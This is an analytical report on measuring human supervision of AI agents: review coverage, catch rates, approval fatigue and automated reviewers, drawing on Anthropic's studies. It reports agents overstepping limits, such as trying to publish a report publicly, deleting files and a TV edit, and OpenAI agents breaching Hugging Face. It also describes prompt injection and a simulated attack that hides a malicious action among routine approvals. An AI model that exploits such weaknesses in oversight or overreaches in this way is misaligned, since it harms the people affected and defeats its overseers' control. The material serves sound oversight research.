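# Which deployment settings give AI the least human supervision per consequential action

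## What AI agents do and how people supervise them

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running commands, sending messages, changing records or moving money, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Companies now use agents to write software, run servers, place trades, answer customers and do research. People check part of what these agents do, and the share varies greatly between kinds of work. Supervision covers everything people do to set limits on an agent's work, approve or refuse its proposals, and stop or undo its errors.

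### From a task to a chain of actions

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish this model from its harness, the surrounding software that provides instructions and tools and holds passwords and permissions, and from the environment in which actions take effect. The agent works in a loop in which the model writes a next step in a form that software can read, the harness carries it out, and the model uses the result to write the following step. Each use of a tool is a tool call, the smallest unit in which logs record an agent's actions.

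Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug that charges some customers of an online shop twice. The agent reads the bug report, searches the code for the payment function, edits it, and edits it again when a test fails. It may make thirty tool calls without changing anything outside its own copy of the code. Then it puts the new version on the live website and runs a script that refunds everyone who paid twice. Those last two steps are consequential actions, meaning they affect people, money, data or systems outside the agent's workspace and are hard or impossible to undo.

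*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic, sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's own customers and classed 0.8% of them as irreversible. A typical irreversible action was sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of all the calls came from software engineering. The share of consequential actions is probably higher than 0.8%, since some reversible actions are still hard to reverse. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and the company could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. The study classed 73% of calls as having some form of human involvement, but this does not mean that a person looked at each of those calls.

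### Where a person can step in

In the case of the double charges, supervision can begin before the agent starts and go on long after it finishes.

**Setting permissions.** The developer or an administrator decides beforehand which tools, files and passwords the agent gets. Without credentials for the payment system, it cannot issue refunds. This protection needs no human attention while the agent works, but it doesn't stop the agent from misusing the permissions it has, such as by refunding the wrong people. People also grant more permissions than they need to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of the people using the company's coding agent from the command line had written standing permissions for shell commands by June 2026, and many of these rules amounted to permission to run any code.

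**Approving a plan.** Some agents propose a plan before they act. Reading it is an easy way to catch a misunderstood request, and people seem to read plans, since Claude Code users reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. Part of that gap must exist because most single actions are harmless. A plan doesn't cover what the agent does when a step fails. Inside Anthropic, an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, a step that is hard to imagine in any plan. An automated check stopped it.

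**Approving each action.** A person can veto each action before it happens, such as before a refund script moves any money. This helps only if the person understands the command and is still paying attention at the fiftieth request. The decline in attention is called approval fatigue. In one large test, people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A series of actions can also do harm even when each one looks harmless. Approving every action becomes less practical as the series gets longer. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones.

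Experienced users tend to move towards watching the agent and interrupting it. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, though the reasons for interrupting have little to do with averting harm. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much.

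Human monitoring works against errors that unfold slowly and in plain view, but it does little against fast ones. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a coding agent that allegedly erased a developer's work at more than 450 files a second. People can also misjudge what they see. In June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity by agents under evaluation, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

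Agents can also stop to ask for clarification. On the hardest tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the easiest, and more often than its users interrupted it. This helps only when the model detects its own uncertainty.

**Checking the finished work.** The developer reads the completed fix before it goes into the shop's code. This is a strong check as long as everything stays in the workspace until someone accepts it. The self-driving company Nuro, for instance, runs research agents overnight, and its staff review the resulting code changes in the morning. The check can't prevent mistaken refunds, emails or deletions if they have already happened by the time a person reads the result.

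**Auditing logs.** An audit cannot prevent the action it uncovers, but it can prevent the next one and shorten the detection delay, which is the time between a harmful action and a responsible person learning of it. Both require adequate logs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 agent products and found detailed records of actions in 10. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or told users only that they had reached a usage limit.

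Looking at a proposed or completed action counts as human review only if the person can still stop or undo it. An audit that finds a mistaken refund in time to recover the money qualifies, but reading last month's record of an unrecoverable deletion does not.

### Controls that work without a person watching

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, works on a hosted virtual computer with limited network access. Inside a sandbox, the bug-fixing agent could ruin its copy of the code without interrupting the shop's business. But a sandbox can have flaws, and it doesn't protect systems the agent needs real access to in order to be useful. Staufer and colleagues found sandboxing or similar isolation documented for only 9 of the 30 products, though others may have it without documenting it.

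A hard limit is a rule enforced by software that caps what an agent can do whatever it decides, such as a ceiling of $500 a day on refunds. It limits the loss but does not check whether refunds below the cap are correct, so $499 of wrong refunds will go through. Anthropic uses the similar phrase "hard denies" for kinds of action that its automated check should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. Hard denies are weaker than a cap in the payment system because a model still has to recognise that an action is one of the forbidden kinds.

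An automated reviewer is a separate AI model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. In Claude Code's "auto mode", such a model reviews each tool call. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. An automated reviewer does not tire, but it misses things, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Automated review also makes supervision harder to measure, because each approval that moves from a person to a model lowers the number of human reviews, even where the model reviews more accurately.

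### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the most widely used scale of agent autonomy, which sorts agents by the role left to the user. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a design choice separate from ability. For example, a very capable agent that must consult its user before every step has low autonomy.

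*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five levels and traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. Other scales grade the agent's performance or role, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains. The user's role is a more useful basis here because it shows where a person can review what the agent does. The last column below shows roughly where five settings fall on the scale.

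| Level | User's role | What the user does | Where the settings fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs; the agent acts on request | Code completion |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; can take over at any time | Closely supervised coding |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Many coding agents; infrastructure agents that discuss a repair before making it |
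| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockages and signs off on consequential actions | Coding with few prompts; infrastructure changes behind an approval step; payments that need confirmation |
| 5 | Observer | Reads logs; can only switch the agent off | Automated trading; customer support triggered by incoming messages; unattended research runs inside AI companies |

The evidence is stronger for some of these placements than for others. Feng and colleagues themselves put GitHub's coding agent at level 3, the coding agent Devin at level 4 and The AI Scientist, an automated research system, at level 5, all as of June 2025. For customer support, the best evidence is from Staufer and colleagues, who found that business agents often run at levels 3 to 5 once deployed, triggered by an incoming email or a database change, with nobody involved in the task itself. They also found that some browser agents,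 which operate websites on a user's behalf, stop for confirmation before a payment. The placement of infrastructure is the least certain because practice depends so much on what each company lets its agents access.

The levels describe how an agent is meant to work, and they cannot replace a count of consequential actions and reviews. A level 4 user who approves everything without reading it is effectively an observer, a problem that Feng and colleagues list as open. Their "user" may also be another AI agent, so a level 3 agent could consult its user at every turn without ever reaching a human. An agent that only does arithmetic, unattended, is at level 5 but poses no threat. Zhu and Cai object to any single ladder of autonomy because it hides how much authority a system has and how directly its actions affect the outside world.

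### Mistakes, hijacking and loss of control

A serious incident is one in which an AI system's actions cause major loss, damage, outage or unauthorized access. Many begin as plain mistakes. In one case, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season, which narrower permissions would have prevented.

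Attackers usually hijack agents through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a database entry, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. A support request might contain a line telling the agent to export the customer list. Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses of this kind in two of the five browser agents they examined. Attackers target settings with money and data, and they can deliberately make a harmful action look routine to whoever reviews it, which doesn't happen with an honest mistake.

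In a loss of control, an AI system keeps acting against its operators' intent and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Definitions differ a good deal on how bad things must be. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, speaks of people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, found no agreed meaning and proposed degrees instead:

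- deviation, which does some harm but is fairly easy to contain;
- bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain;
- strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

A test based on whether correction is prompt includes much milder events than the *International AI Safety Report* describes. An early loss of control would probably fall into one of the two less severe degrees.

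In practice the categories overlap. Stix and colleagues argue that an ordinary malfunction could cause a loss of control without any conflict between the system's goals and its operators' wishes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) allows that loss of control could come about accidentally or intentionally and involve one system or many. The categories differ most clearly in what happens when an operator intervenes. An agent that has made a mistake stops when its operator halts it, and so does a hijacked agent once the operator notices. In a loss of control, the attempt to stop the agent fails or takes effect too late to matter. By this test, the OpenAI episode was a lapse of supervision in June, because the staff on call chose to let the evaluation run and nothing in Axios' account suggests that an attempt to stop it had failed.

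The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for a loss of control: the system has the capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. Thin supervision provides opportunity, but it does not make a system more capable or more inclined to resist correction, and it does not by itself put anything valuable within reach. Dividing the number of consequential actions by the number of human reviews shows where supervision is thinnest, but not whether trouble will come first in those settings or in better-supervised ones where a single failure does more damage.

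## Counting consequential actions and human reviews

The number of consequential actions per human review depends heavily on what counts as an action and what counts as a review. An agent that emails customers all day looks harmless if emails aren't counted, and a careless user looks diligent if every click on "approve" counts as a review. Comparisons between settings such as coding and trading therefore need to use the same definitions of both.

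### Step 1: decide which actions are consequential

Companies already need a rule for which actions are consequential so they can decide when an agent should ask permission. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a proposed action may call for a closer check if it reaches into another service, could reveal private information or is hard to reverse. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* also considers how serious the consequences of a failure could be. For counting, these criteria reduce to whether an action affects anything outside the agent's workspace, how easily it can be reversed and how much harm it could do.

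Reversibility is the hardest to judge, because an undo command often doesn't restore everything. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) grade agents' actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover from, and irreversible. They call an action restorable only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the operator can restore that state alone, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A compensable action leaves some difference, but a known further step can make up for it at a limited cost.

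A workable rule follows from this. An action counts if it takes effect outside the workspace and the operator cannot restore the earlier state on those terms, unless the worst plausible harm falls below a stated floor. Applied to five common actions, the rule gives these results:

| Action | Leave out | Count |
|---|---|---|
| File edit | Inside the workspace, with the earlier version saved | In settings or shared files that other people or live systems already depend on |
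| Refund | In a test system, or queued and still cancellable | Once the money leaves, since recovering it depends on the customer or the bank |
| Code merge (adding finished code to the shared version) | When a separate release step follows; count the release instead | When merging automatically puts the code on a live system |
| Market order | Simulated, or cancelled before anyone trades against it | Once filled, since a reverse trade costs whatever the market then charges |
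| Message to a stranger | Saved as a draft | Once sent, even if the sender can delete the stored copy |

How consequential a file edit is depends partly on where the file is. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which agents run scientific computations. These agents edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but must always ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because a changed configuration file could widen the agent's own permissions. The consequences also depend on whether other people have since changed the same work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that someone else had since edited, they erased the later edit every time. They saw a similar problem in Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code. After a colleague had added a further change, the documented undo removed the colleague's change from the shared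 history and left the agent's in place.

An action should also count as consequential if it could do serious harm before anybody is likely to notice, even if the action itself can be reversed. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes tests in which an early web-browsing agent without its safeguards made 13 troublesome errors on 100 everyday tasks. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including a medication reminder set for the wrong date. Correcting the reminder would not undo a dose already missed because of it.

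Each effect counts as one consequential action, so a script that refunds 400 customers in a single tool call counts as 400. Any minimum harm threshold should also apply to the combined harm from a run of similar actions. Otherwise, ten thousand wrong refunds of $4 each would never be counted. Messages are harder to classify because most do no harm and nobody can tell which ones do without reading them. It seems safest to count every message to an outsider but report messages separately from payments and deletions.

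Even a written rule leaves a lot to judgement. Sufi rated 148 agent tools on the five-class scale, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, and matched the project's draft labels on only 75. Sufi's ratings were stricter than the draft on 67 tools and more lenient on six. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. The choice of rule can also change the total. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs from two benchmarks, containing 8,761 tool calls, and compared several rules for when to ask a person. A rule that flagged only high-severity actions would have stopped the agents 1,087 times, while one that flagged anything that writes or changes data would have stopped them 1,895 times. Where the data allow it, a comparison of settings should give both a strict and a loose count.

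### Step 2: decide what counts as a review

A human review requires a person who can still stop or undo the action. Approval from an automated reviewer, however accurate, therefore does not count, and a standing permission does not count as a review of the later actions it allows. For example, ChatGPT offers some users an "Always allow" button, which approves the action on screen and lets supported future actions go ahead without a prompt. Clicking it counts as a review of the first action only, because the user never sees the others.

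The count should also exclude reviews of harmless steps. If a developer approves 50 requests and 48 of them are to read files, the developer has reviewed at most two consequential actions. Counting all 50 would make the agent look far better supervised than it is.

One review can cover many actions, provided the reviewer can see what they are. If a support agent proposes to refund 312 customers and lists their names and amounts, a person who approves the list has reviewed all 312 refunds at once. If the agent proposes only to "resolve the billing complaints", approving that plan covers none of the refunds, because the reviewer cannot know who will be paid or how much. In practice, people may not distinguish between these cases. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful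 proxy" for what it would do. Zhu and Cai point out that someone approving a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level detail, such as a wrong account number.

A coding agent may make hundreds of edits before a developer reads the result, but those edits don't count as consequential actions because they stay in the workspace. The consequential action is the release, which a single review can cover. This is one reason coding can look well supervised even when nobody watches the agent work.

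Reviews after the fact are harder to classify. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes retrospective review, real-time intervention and continuous monitoring, and suggests that an agent may need all three. Whether a retrospective check counts depends on its timing. If a shop holds refunds until midnight, a check at 6 p.m. counts but one the next morning does not. Companies that rely on later checks should be able to show that their reversals work. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a suitable measure, the share of reversible actions that an operator can actually reverse within a declared time.

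Continuous monitoring is the hardest form of review to count, because a person watching a screen does not make a separate decision about each action. A reasonable convention is to count each period of watching as one review, covering only the actions that the person could see and understand in time to stop them. If an agent deletes hundreds of files a second, the review covers almost none of the deletions.

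### Actions per review and review coverage

Let C be the number of consequential actions carried out in a period and V the number of human reviews of such actions in the same period. Actions per review is C/V. Let K be the number of those actions that at least one review covers. Review coverage is s = K/C.

Consider an imaginary refund desk where an agent issues 2,000 refunds a day and staff check 100 of them one at a time, while it is still possible to cancel. C/V is 2,000/100 = 20, and s is 100/2,000 = 5%. In this simple case each figure follows from the other, since 1/20 is 5%. That stops being true once a review can cover several refunds or two people check the same one:

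| How staff check 2,000 refunds | V | K | C/V | s | Refunds nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 refunds, one at a time | 100 | 100 | 20 | 5% | 1,900 |
| 50 refunds, each checked by two people | 100 | 50 | 20 | 2.5% | 1,950 |
| 100 lists of 20 refunds | 100 | 2,000 | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| One list of all 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 100% | 0 |

The top three desks all have 20 actions per review, yet one of them checks every refund and another leaves 1,950 unchecked. The bottom two both have full coverage, but the person who approves 2,000 refunds at once is unlikely to examine many of them. Coverage is the share of actions that a person had some chance to stop, and actions per review gives a rough idea of how thinly that person's attention was spread. In general, C/V equals K/V divided by s, where K/V is the number of distinct actions covered per review. If nobody reviews anything,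 C/V is undefined and s is zero.

Neither figure reflects which actions get checked. If staff pick the 100 largest refunds and these make up half the money, coverage is 5% by number but 50% by value. Checking the largest refunds is a sensible use of limited staff time for catching honest mistakes, but it works less well against a fraudster who learns the threshold and keeps every request below it.

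It is also useful to measure how long reviews take. *Toward a Science of Intent* proposes "ratification burden", the human-seconds spent per authorised action. If each individual check takes 90 seconds, staff at the first desk spend 9,000 seconds a day, or 4.5 seconds per refund issued. Someone who spends twenty minutes on the list of 2,000 gives each refund 0.6 seconds. Companies could log the necessary data fairly easily. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking approvals per hour, how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the agent. It also recommends planting known errors to see whether reviewers find them, which would help estimate the catch rate.

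Reviewing the same share of work doesn't make every system equally reliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Presumably the second system was better at sending its doubtful cases to a person.

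### Anthropic's study of tool calls

No public dataset gives C, V and K for any large group of agents. A study Anthropic published in February 2026 comes closest. It used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude.

For each call, Claude read the surrounding instructions and conversation and judged how complex the task was, whether a human was involved and whether the action was reversible. It also scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant an error would have no consequences, and a 10 meant it could do substantial harm. The autonomy scale ran from following explicit human instructions to operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged their scores, leaving out clusters with too few calls or customers.

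The study found that 73% of calls had some human involvement and 0.8% appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Humans were involved in 87% of calls for tasks like editing a line of code, but only 67% for tasks like writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this may be partly because complex work comes disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

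The published clusters come from the extremes of the two scales. These are some of them:

| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys in ordinary-looking software | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
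| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Checking that computer systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Few clusters combined high risk with high autonomy, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest, including much of the apparent data theft, were security tests. The scores are best read as a ranking, because Claude had no fixed criteria for each level. Cryptocurrency trading scored surprisingly low on risk compared with releasing software fixes. The sums may have been small or the trades simulated, but Anthropic could not check.

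Anthropic acknowledges other limits. The data cover one provider over a few months from late 2025 to early 2026. Anthropic could not link separate API calls into whole sessions, so a harmful sequence of innocent-looking steps would not show up. Sampling by tool call gives more weight to jobs with many steps, such as coding, than to an agent that makes a single payment and stops. Privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand, though they validated the classifications against internal data where they could.

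The figures for human involvement can be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes found a human where there was none. This could happen when the text contained a person's message that the agent was only moderating or analysing. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound on human involvement. However, a customer's staff might review an agent's output later, in systems Anthropic cannot see.

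### The missing joint figure

Anthropic did not publish the share of irreversible actions that had no human involved, which is the number that matters for supervision. That share could be high even though irreversible actions are rare (0.8%) and people are involved in most actions (73%).

The two published percentages are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 100% of irreversible calls having no human involved. In a sample of 998,481 calls, 0.8% is about 8,000 irreversible calls, and 27% is about 270,000 calls without a human. All 8,000 could be among those 270,000, or among the 729,000 calls with a human. If reversibility and human involvement were independent, 27% of the irreversible calls, or roughly 2,200, would have no human involved.

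There are reasons to expect a link in either direction. Developers often add a confirmation step before a payment or an email, which would put the share below 27%. The Operator agent, for example, asked for confirmation in 92% of the test cases that called for it. But businesses also build agents so that nobody has to attend to routine messages, and Anthropic uses sending a message as its example of an irreversible action. The meeting-reminder cluster, which has an autonomy score of 7.6, is one such case. Cluster averages cannot show which way the link runs, because one cluster can contain both supervised and unsupervised calls.

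Anthropic could probably close much of this gap without new data, because Claude judged both reversibility and human involvement for calls in the same sample. A table of irreversible calls with and without a human in the loop, broken down by industry, would narrow the range considerably. The table would not give s, because "a human in the loop in some way" includes people who gave an instruction and never looked at the resulting action. It also would not give C/V, which requires a count of reviews.

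### Substitute measures and how they mislead

Without direct counts, researchers use measures that are easier to observe, the simplest of which is how long an agent runs between human turns. In Anthropic's coding tool, the median was about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of runs went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic calls this an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A faster model, or several agents working in parallel, can do the same work in less time and so appear less autonomous. Run time also doesn't measure the number of consequential actions, since an agent can read documents for forty minutes without taking any, or delete a database in two seconds.

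Counting steps removes the effect of speed. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and found that 68% of the systems in use or on trial ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Even a system that runs for only a few steps may be loosely supervised, because one of those steps may be a bank transfer that a person looks at only afterwards. The survey also gave a system with a hundred users the same weight as one with a million. Its responses date from the second half of 2025 and probably over-represent the researchers' professional networks.

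Another approach is to look at the tools agents have. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools and separated those that only read or analyse from "action tools", which change something. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The trend suggests that agents can do more, but downloads don't measure how often agents act, because a developer may install a payment tool and never use it, or install it once and make a million payments. The study also counts file editing as an action, even in a workspace where it harms nobody. Stein grades the stakes by occupation, using a survey that asked workers how much their decisions affect others, so a trivial task in a high-stakes job scores highly. The download data contain no information about human review.

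Researchers can also judge an agent by its design. Scales like the one Feng and colleagues propose classify agents by the role left to the user, and *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes a way to score an agent's code for impact and oversight without running it. Scoring the code is safe and takes few resources, and it can reveal that an agent has no approval step. If there is an approval step, though, the code doesn't show whether the user reads every request, approves two thousand at once or has switched the prompts off.

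## Estimating how much a review catches

Even a complete log of approvals does not show how often reviewers would refuse a harmful action. If they let most harmful actions through, a heavily reviewed setting may be little safer than one with no reviews. A fair comparison of settings therefore has to weight the number of reviews by the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch.

### The catch rate and the unchecked share

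The catch rate, d, is the probability that a review stops a harmful action it covers. If reviews are equally likely to cover harmful and harmless actions, people stop a fraction s·d of the harmful ones, where s is review coverage. The unchecked share, 1 − s·d, is the fraction of harmful actions that no human review stops.

Suppose a company makes a person approve every action, so that s = 1, and its reviewers catch 13.6% of the harmful ones, which is the rate Anthropic measured in a 2026 experiment. The unchecked share is 1 − 1 × 0.136, or 86.4%. Other combinations give these results:

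| Review practice | s | d | Unchecked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action, with little attention | 100% | 13.6% | 86.4% |
| Approve one action in twenty, with little attention | 5% | 13.6% | 99.3% |
| Approve one action in five, carefully | 20% | 68% | 86.4% |
| Approve every action, carefully | 100% | 68% | 32% |

A team that carefully reads one action in five stops as many harmful actions as a team that clicks through all of them. It stops more if it can tell which actions need review, because it then reads a larger share of the harmful actions than of all actions.

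Approval logs are not enough to estimate d. If one of 100 requests is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, but a careless reviewer might too. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show rubber-stamping. Measuring d requires knowing in advance which actions are harmful, and the simplest way to know is to plant harmful actions among the requests.

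### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode, its automated reviewer, the default in Claude Code, Anthropic measured how often people approve dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

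The testers blocked it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, the testers caught six, or about 5%, which is well below their overall rate. Adding them to auto mode would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. Six is a small number, but the low rate suggests that commands that are hard for a model to recognise are also hard for people. A second reviewer therefore adds less than it would if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent.

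People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest measurement so far of approval fatigue in people supervising agents. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because about 83% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through if people had kept blocking them at the early rate.

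The catch rate on real projects could be much higher than 13.6%. The testers worked on an artificial codebase and had nothing to lose, while developers whose own files are at risk have more reason to read a command. The rate could also be lower, because people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real agent's worst action often resembles the actions before it. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

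Anthropic was also testing its own product and wanted customers to adopt it. In a blog post the day after the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant clicking. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. The low figure for human reviewers is probably roughly right, because the test was simple and the gap was very large. The exact number is less reliable, especially for a different setting such as a bank's payment desk.

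Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was as serious as damage to a live system, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the job, so the difference could partly reflect the kinds of work involved.

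Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single prompts. This difference does not give a catch rate, because people reject plans for being clumsy or irrelevant as well as for being dangerous. It does suggest that they push back when a request comes once, in readable language, while they are thinking about the task.

### Why people miss harmful actions

Two smaller studies found much higher catch rates under different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and banking. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching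 actions.

This task was easier than the coding experiment because the prompts described each action in plain language, the session took about eleven minutes, and more than a third of the prompts involved overreach, so participants had no time to get into the habit of approving everything. The harm was also more debatable. Participants approved an unrequested call to the airport 88% of the time but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time, and some may have welcomed the call.

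Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied review of finished work. They gave 36 Python programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced a silent defect, meaning one that the visible tests did not reveal. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Self-rated beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

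| What people had to catch | Reviewers | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous command among many routine prompts | 1,053 paid testers | 13.6% |
| A hidden fault in finished code | 36 programmers | 39% |
| Everyday actions beyond the assigned task | 34 people outside software | 59.6% |

The spread is wide enough that any estimate of the unchecked share needs a range of values for d. The catch rate seems to be lowest where harmful actions are rare and their descriptions are technical, as in most work on live computer systems.

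Reviewers are also poor judges of their own performance, so a company will learn little by asking them whether they are paying attention. In 34 of the 43 tasks where Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed the defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed. Yan's participants likewise reported a strong sense of control under all three permission systems in the study, including the one that let the most overreach through.

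Reviewers miss some harmful actions because the prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever code the script contains, and even a rested and careful person would have to open the file to judge it.

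*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to get on with the job, and warns against reading it as growing trust. That matters for any product that treats a user's past approvals as permission for future actions.

Attackers can exploit approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, and Anthropic identify it as a core vulnerability, and that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to induce it. Turan (2026) simulated such an attack in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request until it reaches 20%. If an attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 routine ones, and the system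 sends most of them for review, the reviewer approves the malicious action about 40% of the time.

In the same simulation, asking for more reviews eventually makes the system less safe. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when the system sent only the 64% it scored as riskiest. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, not from human data.

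Anthropic's figures suggest a less dramatic curve, because its reviewers started at 17% rather than 100%. Suppose one of 200 prompts is harmful, and a reviewer catches 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts they see and 5% after that. Reviewing all 200 stops the harmful action 8% of the time, compared with about 4% for a random 50. If a filter can pick 50 prompts that include the harmful one nine times out of ten, the chance of stopping it rises to about 15%. Reviewing fewer prompts therefore helps only when the filter is good at choosing which ones to keep.

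Even then the gain is uncertain. In another arm of Yan's study, a model let eight harmless actions through without asking and sent ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. People approved 46% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than the 40% approved by participants who saw every action. They were no stricter even though they saw fewer prompts and a much higher share of those prompts were real problems. People might become stricter over weeks of use, or they might treat prompts as a formality however rarely they appear.

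### How automated reviewers work

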